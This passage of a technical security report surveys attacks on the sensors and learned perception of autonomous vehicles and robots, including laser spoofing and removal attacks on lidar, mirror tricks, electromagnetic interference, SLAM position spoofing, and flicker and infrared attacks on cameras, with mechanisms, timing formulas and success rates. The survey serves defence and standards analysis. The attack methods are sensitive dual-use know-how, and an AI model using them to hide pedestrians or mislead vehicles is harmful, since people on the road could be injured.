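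OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a draft top ten for machine learning that fills one of the gaps in ATLAS. It includes the Output Integrity Attack, in which an attacker changes a model's results after the model has produced them. This is the main danger of a server takeover. In OWASP's example, an attacker alters the diagnoses from a hospital's model, so patients receive the wrong treatment.

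### The general security catalogues

ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems in the October 2026 release, plus 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques for industrial control systems. The release also adds AI-focused techniques to the enterprise section, so the two catalogues may overlap more in future.

The enterprise section describes data tampering more precisely than ATLAS does. Its Data Manipulation technique has separate sub-techniques for stored data, data in transit and data as software presents it to a user. A security team would easily recognise that stored data could be altered in a feature store, and data in transit on a sensor cable. The descriptions cover misleading people or business processes, but not how a model might react to a changed input.

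For sensors, the industrial section is more useful. Manipulation of View covers falsifying the information that reaches operators or controllers, and Denial of View covers cutting it off. Removing a pedestrian's points from a truck's lidar data resembles the first, and dazzling the truck's camera resembles the second. But these entries grew out of attacks on plant networks, where an intruder typically forges messages from equipment. An engineer would have to extend them to attacks in which the message is genuine but the measurement it reports has been falsified.

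GPS spoofing has clear entries in CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns. Counterfeit GPS Signals describes broadcasting false signals that resemble real ones. Carry-Off GPS Attack describes a gradual version, in which the receiver locks on to false signals that at first match the real ones and then shift its calculated position away from the true one. Neither entry deals with a learned component, but an analyst who had never heard of the attack would understand from them that any system relying on GPS is exposed.

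Two newer catalogues focus on devices and vehicles. MITRE's EMB3D links the features of an embedded device to the threats they expose it to, such as malicious firmware on a device that installs updates without authentication. This makes it more useful for attacks on a lidar's firmware than for attacks that mislead the lidar with light. The Automotive Threat Matrix adapts ATT&CK to vehicles. It comes from Auto-ISAC, the car industry's group for sharing information about cyber threats, and has one tactic for manipulating a vehicle's environment and another for affecting its functions. Sensor attacks therefore fit more naturally into it than into ATLAS, and it also covers effects on the vehicle's behaviour.

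The table gives the most useful entry for each attack in the two kinds of catalogue.

| Attack | AI catalogues | General security catalogues |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar erasure | General entry: ATLAS, Physical Environment Access | General entry: ATT&CK, Manipulation of View |
| Camera blinding | Named: ATLAS, Physical Countermeasures | General entry: ATT&CK, Denial of View |
| Virtual-camera injection | General entry: ATLAS, Generate Deepfakes (a case study names the attack) | General entry: ATT&CK, Impersonation |
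| GPS spoofing | General entry: ATLAS, Physical Environment Access | Named: CAPEC, Counterfeit GPS Signals |
| Altered data in transit | General entry: ATLAS, Craft Adversarial Data | Covered without its effect on a model: ATT&CK, Data Manipulation |
| Feature-store tampering | General entry: ATLAS, Craft Adversarial Data | Covered without its effect on a model: ATT&CK, Data Manipulation |
| Model-server takeover | Named: OWASP, Output Integrity Attack | Covered without its effect on a model: ATT&CK, Exploit Public-Facing Application |
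| Altered system prompt | Named: ATLAS, Modify AI Agent Configuration | Covered without its effect on a model: ATT&CK, Data Manipulation |

None of the eight attacks is graded "absent", so it is not literally true that both kinds of catalogue miss them. Catalogue entries name four of the attacks, and a case study names a fifth. Together, the two kinds of catalogue cover tampering with data in transit and with feature stores reasonably well, because ATT&CK describes the tampering and ATLAS describes how modified inputs can mislead a model.

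Lidar erasure has the weakest coverage. Its two entries are so general that a newcomer would not infer from either that a laser can make a pedestrian disappear from the sensor's data. This supports adding an entry to the AI catalogues, though only for this attack and perhaps a few like it. The grades involve judgement. A strict reader might lower the grade for camera blinding because ATLAS describes only acquiring the equipment. A more generous reader might accept the mention of laser pointers as covering lidar too.

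### Whether vehicle standards apply to a false signal from outside

Unlike threat catalogues, which describe what an attacker might try, vehicle standards also set out what a manufacturer has to do. An attack can still fall outside their scope. The laser at the fence is hard to classify because it interferes with the vehicle's sensing without touching its electronics or entering its network.

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for the approval of new road vehicles in the EU, Japan and many other countries. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including spoofed messages, such as false GNSS messages, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. GPS spoofing clearly falls under the regulation. Lidar erasure probably does too, although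 the word "sensors" is the only basis for this in the list. Manufacturers must also assess any relevant risks that the list omits.

The regulation's main remedy for spoofed messages is for the vehicle to verify their authenticity and integrity. This can work for radio messages that carry a digital signature, but a lidar has no signature to check in the light returning from a worker's jacket unless its designers have built a recognisable pattern into the pulses.

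A yard truck may not have to meet the UN regulation, because the regulation governs the approval of road vehicles and some yard trucks never leave private land. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

Manufacturers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) to organise the engineering work behind such an approval. The standard covers cybersecurity risks to a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. Engineers identify assets whose confidentiality, integrity or availability matters, describe the damage that could follow if an attacker compromised one, and work out how an attacker might do so. If they treat the lidar's point cloud as an asset, erasing a pedestrian from it is a loss of integrity and falls under the standard.

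This procedure connects attacks to harm in a way that ATLAS does not. In the standard's example, a spoofed signal turns off a car's headlamps while it is travelling at night, and the car hits a tree. Engineers could analyse lidar erasure in the same way, but somebody on the team would first have to know that the attack is possible, probably from a catalogue.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions are inadequate even though nothing has broken, typically when low sun dazzles a camera. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a vandal dazzling the camera with a torch belongs in the security analysis, even though the torch could produce the same image and detector response as the sun.

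ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses unsafe behaviour in road vehicles that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in their AI elements. A detector's response to a laser attack might count as an inadequate output, although the laser itself falls outside these categories. A developer could reasonably use the standard to examine how the detector behaves when lidar points are missing, whatever the cause. The security team would still need to assess whether someone could remove them deliberately.

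These boundaries can split a single hazard among several teams. Suppose the lidar points from a pedestrian disappear. If heavy rain absorbed the pulses, the problem falls under ISO 21448. If a receiver failed, it falls under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. If somebody fired a laser at the sensor, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams, however.

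### A missing technique and a missing link to harm

People who complain that a catalogue misses an attack may mean that it omits the technique, so nothing in the list would make an analyst think of the attack. Or they may mean that it lists the technique without linking it to the hazard it can create, so the analyst recognises the attack but not its importance.

The problem with lidar erasure is mostly that the catalogues lack the technique. A short entry explaining that a laser can remove chosen objects from a lidar's view would fix most of it. The catalogues already cover the technique for a server takeover, so more entries about break-ins would not help. A warehouse's security team may know exactly how an intruder could enter the computer that processes lidar data, but may still think only of downtime or stolen software and never consider what the truck would do if the server reported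 an empty lane.

Defenders of the catalogues usually argue that nobody designed them to list consequences. MITRE describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques. The harm from a missed pedestrian depends on the specific truck and yard, so nobody could write it into an entry in advance.

MITRE's advice on testing likewise leaves consequences to the people who know the system. In its AI Red Team mitigation, MITRE tells organisations to document the potential consequences of failure or misuse, consider physical as well as digital attack paths, and measure the effect on the whole system. But it also tells them to use ATLAS to identify relevant attacks, so a team that relied on ATLAS alone could still overlook lidar erasure.

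The defence is convincing for specific hazards but weaker for broad types of harm, because the catalogues already list some of these. ATLAS divides its External Harms technique into five sub-techniques: financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of AI intellectual property. None mentions bodily injury. The user harm entry is broad enough to include it, but its examples are financial and reputational harm. The example in the societal harm entry is the exposure of children to vulgar content. ATT&CK's industrial section has entries for damage to property and loss of safety, so MITRE evidently considers physical consequences suitable for a catalogue. MITRE could add physical injury to the harms in ATLAS without predicting what any particular truck will do.

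The two ATLAS techniques are not linked to defences either. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, connects attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects that both involve, such as files and network traffic. The D3FEND pages for the two techniques, MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* and *Physical Countermeasures*, list no such objects yet and include a request for contributions. This may be partly because light in front of a lens is not a digital object. Contributors could start with the point cloud that the lidar produces from that light and the list of detections that a server sends to the planner, which are both digital objects.

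## Whether lasers and mirrors can add or erase objects in lidar data

Lidar erasure has the weakest catalogue entries of the eight attacks, but that gap matters much only if someone could erase an object outside a laboratory. Researchers first fooled a lidar with a laser in 2015. Ten years later, a team in Japan and California hid a pedestrian from the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h. Most of the work in between used a single model of lidar, and newer models resist some attacks much better than others because of how a lidar measures distance.

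### How a false pulse becomes a false distance

A lidar fires a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The light has to travel to the object and back, so

distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

Light covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so a lidar pulse takes 80 nanoseconds to reach a pedestrian 12 metres away and return. If the lidar instead accepts a pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds later, it overestimates the distance by 0.3 × 67 / 2, or about 10 metres, and places the point 22 metres away in the same direction.

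A basic lidar does not check whether the light it receives came from its own laser. The direction of each point depends on where the lidar was aiming, and the distance depends only on when the light arrived. If an attacker's pulse arrives while the lidar is aiming at empty road, the lidar records a point in mid-air. With enough of these points, the attacker can reproduce the shape of the back of a car.

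If a real object lies in that direction, the lidar receives both its echo and the false pulse. Many lidars record only the strongest echo by default, so a brighter false pulse replaces the real echo, and the object's point moves to a distance set by the timing of the attacker's pulse. Doing this to every point on a pedestrian's body leaves no points where the pedestrian is standing.

An attacker who copies the lidar's pulse and sends it back always does so after a delay, so the false object appears farther away than his equipment. To make one appear closer, he has to predict when the lidar will fire next and send his pulse early. Much of the work on attacks and defenses has focused on that prediction.

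### Adding objects that are not there

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces the early attacks. In 2015 Petit and colleagues relayed a lidar's own pulses and produced at least 200 points, but only behind their equipment and in line with it. Two years later Shin and colleagues synchronised their laser with the lidar's firing schedule and could place points closer to the lidar, but only about 10. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reached 60 points in 2019. According to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), their optimised patterns created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of Apollo. The experiments in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* raised the stable maximum to 200 points, enough to deceive three detectors with a sparse imitation of a half-hidden car.

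With so few points, these attackers had to exploit a weakness in the detector. Sato and colleagues improved the optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points, in patterns that included a car, a person and some text. They found that an attacker with this equipment could make an object appear close ahead without exploiting such a weakness. Better lasers therefore make injection less dependent on the model.

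Another attack, PLA-LiDAR, injected up to 4,200 points. Zhang and colleagues report that it caused false detections at rates of 51% to 98% on two widely used detectors. Its developers also tried it between moving vehicles, but *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, notes that the attacker and the victim drove at similar speeds. The lidar was therefore almost stationary relative to the attacker.

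Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Velodyne VLP-16, an early spinning lidar that became the usual target after Shin and colleagues attacked it in 2017. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars and could inject a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. Earlier researchers had assumed this ability without clearly demonstrating it, and some had used VLP-16 measurements to justify threat models for driving systems in general.

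Defenders can try to reject the false light or recognise the false object. Shin and colleagues suggested a narrower receiving angle, pulses in random directions, randomised pulse shapes and several sensors with overlapping views. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that Shin's group did not consider any of these a complete answer. CARLO, the defence that accompanied the 200-point attack, checks whether an object is physically consistent. A car that produces very few points should be distant or partly hidden, so one that appears nearby and in full view is suspicious. A false car made of thousands of points would presumably pass this check more easily, because it need not look sparse.

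### Erasing objects that are there

In 2017, Shin and colleagues also shone a strong continuous laser into the lidar, which hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres square for less than four seconds. Keeping such a powerful beam on a lidar is difficult, and a pedestrian is much larger than the plate.

The Physical Removal Attacks that Cao and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2023 use the lidar's own filtering to erase objects. Lidars and driving software discard echoes from very short range, since these often come from rain or the vehicle's roof. The VLP-16 lidar discards anything closer than 40 centimetres, and the Apollo driving software extends that limit to 90 centimetres by default. Cao and colleagues timed bright false pulses to appear inside this zone. The lidar kept each false echo instead of the real one because the false echo was stronger, and the filter then deleted the false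 echo too. Setting the software's limit to zero would not prevent the attack, because the lidar has its own limit that users usually cannot change.

In the laboratory, a laser 2.5 metres from a VLP-16 lidar sensor reliably erased everything across 45 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view. Ten metres from the sensor, a gap that wide spans more than 7 metres of road. In simulations on recorded street scenes, hiding a car required a much wider gap than hiding a pedestrian. Removing all of a car's points took a gap of 24 degrees, although PointPillars stopped detecting cars at 6 degrees and Apollo at 15. Autoware still detected part of the car's point cluster until 23 degrees.

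Outdoors, the attack weakened with distance, even within the 10 metres that the researchers tested. It also removed fewer points by day than at night, possibly because sunlight contains the same infrared wavelength as the laser. In the most realistic outdoor test, a person walked past a stationary vehicle, 4 metres in front of it, while the laser fired from 8 metres away. All of the person's points disappeared when the person entered the attacked area and reappeared when the person left.

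Moving targets were harder to aim at. In the 5 km/h test, the attack removed all the traffic cone's points 83.6% of the time and at least 90% of them 92.7% of the time. Collisions happened only in a simulator, where Apollo, driving at up to 32 km/h, hit cars and pedestrians that the attack had hidden for as little as 40% of the journey. The simulation assumed the laser removed every point in the attacked area, so its results apply to a perfect attack.

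CARLO did not stop this attack because the attack adds no object for it to check. Cao and colleagues proposed two replacements. Fake Shadow Detection, which looks for empty regions that no object explains, caught 91.2% of attacks but wrongly flagged 17.5% of normal cases. The second, based on horizontal angles, caught every attack and raised almost no false alarms. The results are promising, but the researchers tested both methods on their own attack, and a different way of erasing points might leave different traces.

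### Why newer lidars stop some attacks and not others

Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses so that several can work near each other without interference. This also defeats an attacker who relies on predicting when the lidar will fire. If his prediction is off by 67 nanoseconds, a false point lands 10 metres from where he wanted it, and the points meant to form a car are scattered. Physical Removal Attacks need even greater precision, because a false echo must arrive no more than about 6 nanoseconds after the lidar fires to appear within Apollo's 90-centimetre limit.

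A lidar with pulse fingerprinting sends a pair of pulses separated by a particular interval and accepts only echoes with the same interval. Researchers had expected both features to prevent spoofing or greatly reduce it. Sato and colleagues found that the features blocked attacks that depended on synchronisation, but that an attacker could still erase objects without synchronising.

The high-frequency removal attack floods the lidar with rapid pulses. At least one is likely to arrive during each measurement, and a pulse brighter than the real echo replaces it. The attacker cannot control where the resulting points appear, but hiding a pedestrian only requires moving the points off the pedestrian. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars, and required no knowledge of the lidar's firing schedule. By the usual definitions, this is closer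 to jamming than to spoofing, although the lidar continues to produce a point cloud.

Fingerprinting makes the flood much less effective, because a false pulse must now be paired with another at the right interval. Some pairs still match by chance. Firing faster produces more matches, but it also overheats the attacker's laser and weakens its beam. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), tested two lidars with fingerprinting, the Hesai AT128 and XT32, and found that the original flood removed at most about 20% of the points. They then designed an adaptive version that fires only while the lidar is scanning the target, which gives the laser time to cool. Indoors, it removed all the points in the attacked area on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres from the XT32 with a success rate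 of 98% over 15 seconds.

To succeed this way, the attacker again has to know roughly how the lidar scans, and needs equipment that detects the lidar's pulses to time its own. A more complicated fingerprint would make the attack harder still. But Sato and colleagues argue that manufacturers have little room to add one, because each extra pulse increases the laser energy that could reach someone's eyes or uses up power that the lidar needs for long-range measurements.

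### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Aiming is very difficult at long range because a small error can make the beam miss by metres. Sato and colleagues found that a system using an ordinary camera could locate a lidar at 5 metres but failed at 10. With an infrared camera, which detects the light the lidar itself emits, they could track a lidar from more than 100 metres.

The researchers rented a straight, flat private road and drove a car towards a pedestrian 2 metres to the side of the lane. The laser at the roadside began firing when the car was about 110 metres away. They used the original flood on a Livox Horizon, a newer lidar, and the adaptive version on the AT128. The table gives the share of detections that failed at 60 km/h, with and without the attack.

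| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon tests, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack, and almost always missed them when there was one. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus about 17 metres for each second of reaction time, so the attack still hid the pedestrian past the point where the car should have started braking.

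The AT128 results are more mixed. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector failed about half the time with or without an attack, so the 50% success rate is not evidence that the attack had an effect. The researchers attribute the decline at short range to scans in which their receiver missed the lidar's pulses and the laser did not fire. The detector's poor performance without an attack makes it hard to judge how much fingerprinting protected the pedestrian.

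In an injection test at 60 km/h, on an older lidar with predictable timing, a ghost wall on the road ahead contained about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. Injection may need to succeed for only a few frames to cause hard braking, whereas hiding an obstacle usually requires a sustained attack.

In the most complete test, Sato and colleagues hid a mock parked car from the lidar of a vehicle driven by Autoware, and the vehicle crashed into the mock car. According to their project page, they ran this removal attack at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to protect the equipment and keep people safe. The lidar was also an older Velodyne model. The 60 km/h runs show that an attacker can aim at a fast car, and the crash shows that driving software can act on the false data, but the researchers did not test both in one experiment.

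A promising defence against the flood of false pulses uses data that lidars normally discard. A lidar records the full waveform, which is how the light intensity changes throughout each measurement, then keeps only the peak. The real echo is usually still in the waveform, hidden among stronger false pulses. Modern lidars also take several measurements at once in slightly different directions. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so the same false pulses appear in all the measurements, while the real echoes differ depending on the objects they come from.

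Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, trained a neural network called PULSAR-Net to use these differences. It labels the attack pulses so that software can remove them and look for the real peaks again. They trained it only on synthetic data and installed it on a production-ready lidar that they had developed with a major supplier. It recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests. This is the best direct defense against the flood so far, but most lidars on the market do not give users access to the waveform it needs. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, also used the waveform, but only to detect attacks.

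None of these studies describes a malicious laser attack on a public road, and the researchers staged every physical attack themselves. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a lidar works normally again once the laser stops. An investigator examining it after a crash would find no fault and, without a recording of the raw data, might well blame the object detector.

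### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can also disturb a lidar's electronics without sending it any light. *PhantomLiDAR* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates deliberate electromagnetic interference with the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition, and the parts that steer its beam. Interference can induce a voltage in the receiving circuit that looks like an echo. Interference with the steering could make the lidar assign real distances to the wrong directions. The paper reports 16,000 injected points, more than twice as many as Sato and colleagues' improved laser produced.

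The usual protection is electromagnetic compatibility testing, in which engineers check that a device works normally near other electronics. PhantomLiDAR reports that lidar modules could still pick up the attack signal despite strict testing. These tests mainly address accidental interference, but an attacker can search for the frequencies that most affect a particular lidar. Filtering incoming light would not block a signal that bypasses the lens, so protection would have to come from shielding or from checks inside the lidar.

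### Mirrors

An attacker can mislead a lidar with a mirror and no electronics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors to hide objects and to create false ones. To hide a traffic cone, they angled a mirror to send the lidar's pulses away from the cone, because the lidar records empty space if the light never returns.

To create an object, the mirror has to direct the pulses onto something else, from which they return by the same route. The lidar's calculation assumes a straight path, so the measured distance is

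distance = lidar to mirror + mirror to object.

If the mirror is 6 metres from the lidar and reflects a wall 4 metres from the mirror, a ghost wall appears 10 metres away, behind the mirror. In one of Yahia and colleagues' scenarios, a mirror on a street corner reflects a car's lidar pulses onto the car's own side. The car's software then registers the bodywork as an obstacle in the car's turning path.

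The mirrors cost around $60 in total, and researchers tested them outdoors with a modern Ouster lidar on a vehicle. The false points led to unnecessary emergency braking on an experimental vehicle running Autoware. The researchers used a simulator to explore other traffic and weather conditions safely. A mirror needs no aiming system or synchronisation, but the attacker has to place it in advance and cannot easily adapt it to a car that takes a slightly different path.

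An earlier attack, Shadow Hack, used reflective materials such as aluminium mats to remove lidar points. The resulting gap resembles the shadow a solid object casts in a point cloud and can confuse a detector. Yahia and colleagues note that its developers tested it in simulation and in a basic outdoor trial, and that it only removes points.

Mirrors are a borderline case of a sensor attack. The lidar receives its own pulses and times them correctly, but the attacker has changed the scene, as with a sticker on a road sign. Yahia and colleagues call their method a form of physical adversarial example, and shop windows and wet roads can produce the same errors without an attacker. But unlike a sticker, which leaves the camera's image accurate, a mirror makes the lidar record an object where there is none. The ghost would also remain in the data if the developers replaced the detector, so the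 attack does not depend on the model. Shadow Hack is closer to an attack aimed at the model, because the missing points do harm only if the detector misinterprets the gap.

Checking pulse timing and fingerprints offers little protection against mirrors, because they reflect the lidar's own pulses. Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal imaging, fingerprinting the light and comparing lidar data with other sensors, but acknowledge that each has limits in real conditions. For a vehicle that already has a camera or radar, comparing its data with the lidar's is probably the most practical option.

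### Misleading a vehicle about its own position

Many robots and vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. The software compares each new scan with earlier ones or with a map, and calculates what movement would make the shapes line up. This is called scan matching, and it is central to lidar SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). False points can make the shapes line up in the wrong position, even if the object detector ignores those points.

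Early attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive features, such as open ground, where there are few real surfaces to offset a false wall. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score measuring how vulnerable scan matching is to spoofing, and used it to mislead a robot during a long-distance run. Streets and building interiors seemed safer, because their many real walls and corners would outweigh the false points.

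In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame much of this protection in two ways. They injected a flat or L-shaped wall, whose points all pulled the position estimate in the same direction, whereas the curved wall in earlier attacks pulled it in many directions. They also moved the wall towards and away from the lidar. SLAM software discards matches between points that seem too far apart, so they kept each step just small enough for the software to accept, and the errors built up from scan to scan.

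Nagata and colleagues simulated attacks at 100 locations on each of three routes and counted a position error of at least 3 metres as a success. Across three SLAM programs, the older static-wall attack succeeded 22.8% of the time on average, while D-SLAMSpoof succeeded 87.2% of the time. That threshold is demanding, because an error of only 0.29 metres could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, according to an estimate they cite.

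They also attacked a real VLP-16 indoors, with a success rate of almost 100% for all three programs. This figure comes from running the software 100 times on each recording with different random starting conditions, so it measures how consistently the programs fail on the recorded data more than how often a new physical attack would work. The VLP-16 is also the easiest lidar to attack in this way. Nagata and colleagues expect the method to be less effective on lidars with random timing or fingerprints, and recommend such lidars as a defence.

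Their other defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the lidar's estimate of movement with that of inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not depend on light. When the two disagree too much, the software stops using the lidar, navigates by the inertial sensors and restarts SLAM after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the attacks. Most vehicles already have the sensors it needs. Inertial estimates drift over time, so it works best against short attacks. The researchers also had to tune it in advance, which they say is difficult for an unfamiliar route.

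### What the ATLAS lidar benchmark measures

Each physical experiment covers only a few detectors, so it cannot show which designs are more robust in general. The ATLAS benchmark from Zhang and colleagues (not MITRE's catalogue of the same name) addresses this with more than 460,000 point clouds based on 195 real drives from Waymo's public dataset. In some versions, software adds a ghost car made of 100 to 1,000 points. In others, it deletes points around a real vehicle at rates taken from the 2025 experiments on the AT128. The attacks come in bursts of 32 frames, or about three seconds.

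The benchmark measures how often a detector reports the ghost or misses the real vehicle. Among the nine detectors tested, those that better resisted injection attacks tended to be worse at resisting removal attacks. In the hardest injection test, where the ghost stayed in one place on the road, CenterPoint, which examines one frame at a time and had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the nine, reported the ghost in 32% of cases. MSF-8f, a more accurate detector that combines eight frames, reported it in 54%. In the widest removal test, CenterPoint missed 77% of the vehicles, while PTT, the most accurate detector, missed 50%.

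The advantage in removal tests depends on some points surviving. When the software deleted every point in a 20-degree sector, every detector missed at least 94% of the vehicles. Detectors that combine frames also relied mostly on the latest one. With a 40-degree sector, a four-frame version of CenterPoint missed about 47% of vehicles after one attacked frame and about 90% after four, but only about 15% as soon as a clean frame arrived. An attacker would therefore have to keep the laser on target almost continuously, which is why the aiming results at 60 km/h are important.

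Zhang and colleagues think detectors are vulnerable to injection because of a common training method, in which developers paste cars from one recorded scene into another. A detector trained this way may learn to accept cars that appear without a plausible context, as ghost cars do. As an indirect test, they gave a detector called PHiM a memory of which spaces had been occupied. This helped against removal but made the detector more vulnerable to injection in most settings, as expected if their explanation is right. Retraining the same detectors without the pasted cars would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, developers could reduce the vulnerability by changing the training data, without new hardware.

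Filtering out uncertain detections would not solve the problem, because in most tests at least a fifth of the ghost detections had confidence scores above 0.7. But the benchmark does not measure how often a real attack would succeed. Zhang and colleagues have not checked the results with lasers, and the removal scores count only frames in which the simulated laser fired. On the private road, the real laser sometimes failed to fire as the car came close to the pedestrian.

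## Attacks on cameras, radar and motion sensors

The lasers in the lidar experiments mostly imitated light that a lidar must accept to work. An attacker can also mislead a sensor with energy that its designers never meant it to measure. Sound can make a drone's gyroscope register a rotation that never happened, and infrared light can change how a road sign appears to a camera while the sign looks normal to people.

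### How the wrong kind of energy becomes a reading

Xiao and colleagues call these weaknesses out-of-band vulnerabilities. A sensor is designed to measure a particular physical quantity, as a microphone measures audible sound, but its materials and circuits also respond to other inputs. They can respond to the right kind of energy when it is too strong or at the wrong frequency, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound, or to a different kind of energy. Researchers have sent voice commands to microphones from 25 metres away with a laser, which heats the diaphragm and makes it vibrate as a voice would.

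Such a vibration would do no harm if the electronics discarded it, but they often turn it into a plausible reading. One cause is aliasing. A digital sensor samples its signal at fixed intervals, so a vibration that is too fast for the sampling rate looks like a slow one. If the vibration has frequency f and the sensor takes s samples per second, then

apparent frequency = |f − k × s|,

where k is the whole number nearest to f / s. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 samples per second and someone plays a tone at 20,003 Hz. The sensor reports a gentle rocking at 3 Hz. At exactly 20,000 Hz, every sample catches the vibration at the same point, and the reading shifts by a constant amount. Sensors have filters to remove fast signals before sampling, but real filters let some of a strong signal through.

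The software then receives a number within the normal range, and nothing marks it as false. Ordinary testing rarely reveals the problem, because manufacturers mostly test accuracy with the signals a sensor is supposed to measure. According to Xiao and colleagues, datasheets usually omit how a sensor responds to other signals.

### Blinding a camera or drawing stripes on its image

The simplest attack on a camera is to saturate it with a laser. Xiao and colleagues found demonstrations of attacks on optical sensors from more than 10 metres away, some using hand-held equipment that cost less than $100. The attacker needs no knowledge of the sensor, but usually needs a fixed mount to keep the beam on a distant lens. The attacker also has little control over the result, and software can more easily recognise a washed-out image as a fault than a normal image with one pedestrian missing. The main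 defence is a second sensor of another type, which Xiao and colleagues rate as expensive to install and maintain.

Flickering light gives the attacker more control. Most vehicle cameras use CMOS image sensors, which capture an image row by row, with each row starting its exposure slightly later than the one above. A brief flash therefore reaches only some of the rows and leaves a coloured band across the image. The height of the band is roughly

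rows affected = (exposure time + length of flash) / delay between rows.

With an exposure of 500 microseconds, a flash of 100 microseconds and a delay of 10 microseconds, the band covers 60 rows. People see only steady light if the flashes repeat quickly enough.

*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) tested a laser on seven CMOS cameras and produced these patterns on devices including a Google Nest, an Axis surveillance camera and an iPhone 7. The weakness is evidently common, but the detailed measurements took place in a closed space with little or no light, and daylight would make the stripes fainter.

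Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit the road sign so that they didn't have to aim at a moving lens. Their system, GhostStripe, uses a flickering LED near the sign to produce stripes in the camera's image. The attack needs to cause the same misclassification in frame after frame, because changing outputs may trigger a fail-safe. This is the hard part, since the stripes drift if the flicker doesn't match the camera's frame rate, and the sign's size and position in the image change as the car approaches. GhostStripe tracks the car and adjusts the flicker to compensate.

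Guo and colleagues tested the attack outdoors on a Leopard Imaging camera from Apollo's reference hardware. The basic version made the sign classifier return a wrong label in up to 94% of frames, but the attacker could not choose the label. A second version let the attacker choose it and succeeded up to 97% of the time. This version requires the attacker to clamp a sensor onto the power wire of the victim's camera beforehand, perhaps with the help of a dishonest garage.

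Both percentages are best results, and they measure the classifier's output rather than the car's behaviour. The attacker also needs the camera's specifications and at least a working copy of the recognition network, because they compute the stripes to mislead that network. If the model changed, the sensor weakness that GhostStripe exploits would remain, but the stripe pattern might no longer work. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) reduces the need for precise timing by optimising the flicker to work even when the light and camera are out of sync.

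A camera that exposes all its rows at once would not produce the stripes, but such cameras generally cost more. Another defence Xiao and colleagues list is randomising the order in which the sensor reads its rows. This would scatter each stripe across the image, though its rows could still add noise.

### Infrared light on road signs

Many image sensors respond to near-infrared light (about 780 to 1,000 nanometres), which is invisible to people but appears in the image as red, purple or magenta. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) used this light to change how signs look to a camera, with a spinning display similar to the fans used for "hologram" advertisements in shops. The display's infrared LEDs trace a pattern as they rotate. When the LEDs are off, the spinning blades hide almost nothing of the sign, so an attacker can leave the display in place and switch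 it on remotely for a particular car.

Kühr and colleagues chose where to mount the display by overlaying photographs of it on a picture of the sign at every point of a grid. They varied the brightness, size and viewing angle, and counted how often a classifier made a mistake. This search requires the classifier's answers but not its weights. They then tested the real display on two types of sign with 12 models, at distances of up to 20 metres, and report high success rates.

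The range of models makes it unlikely that the attack depends on a quirk of one network. The 20-metre distance is a more serious limit, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers it in about 1.4 seconds and may already have recognised the sign from farther away and stored the correct answer.

Lighting limits the attack too. The camera captures the whole pattern only if

exposure time ≥ 1 / rotations per second.

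A display that rotates 50 times a second needs an exposure of at least 20 milliseconds, far longer than a camera normally uses in bright sunshine. Kühr and colleagues therefore restrict the attack to dawn and night.

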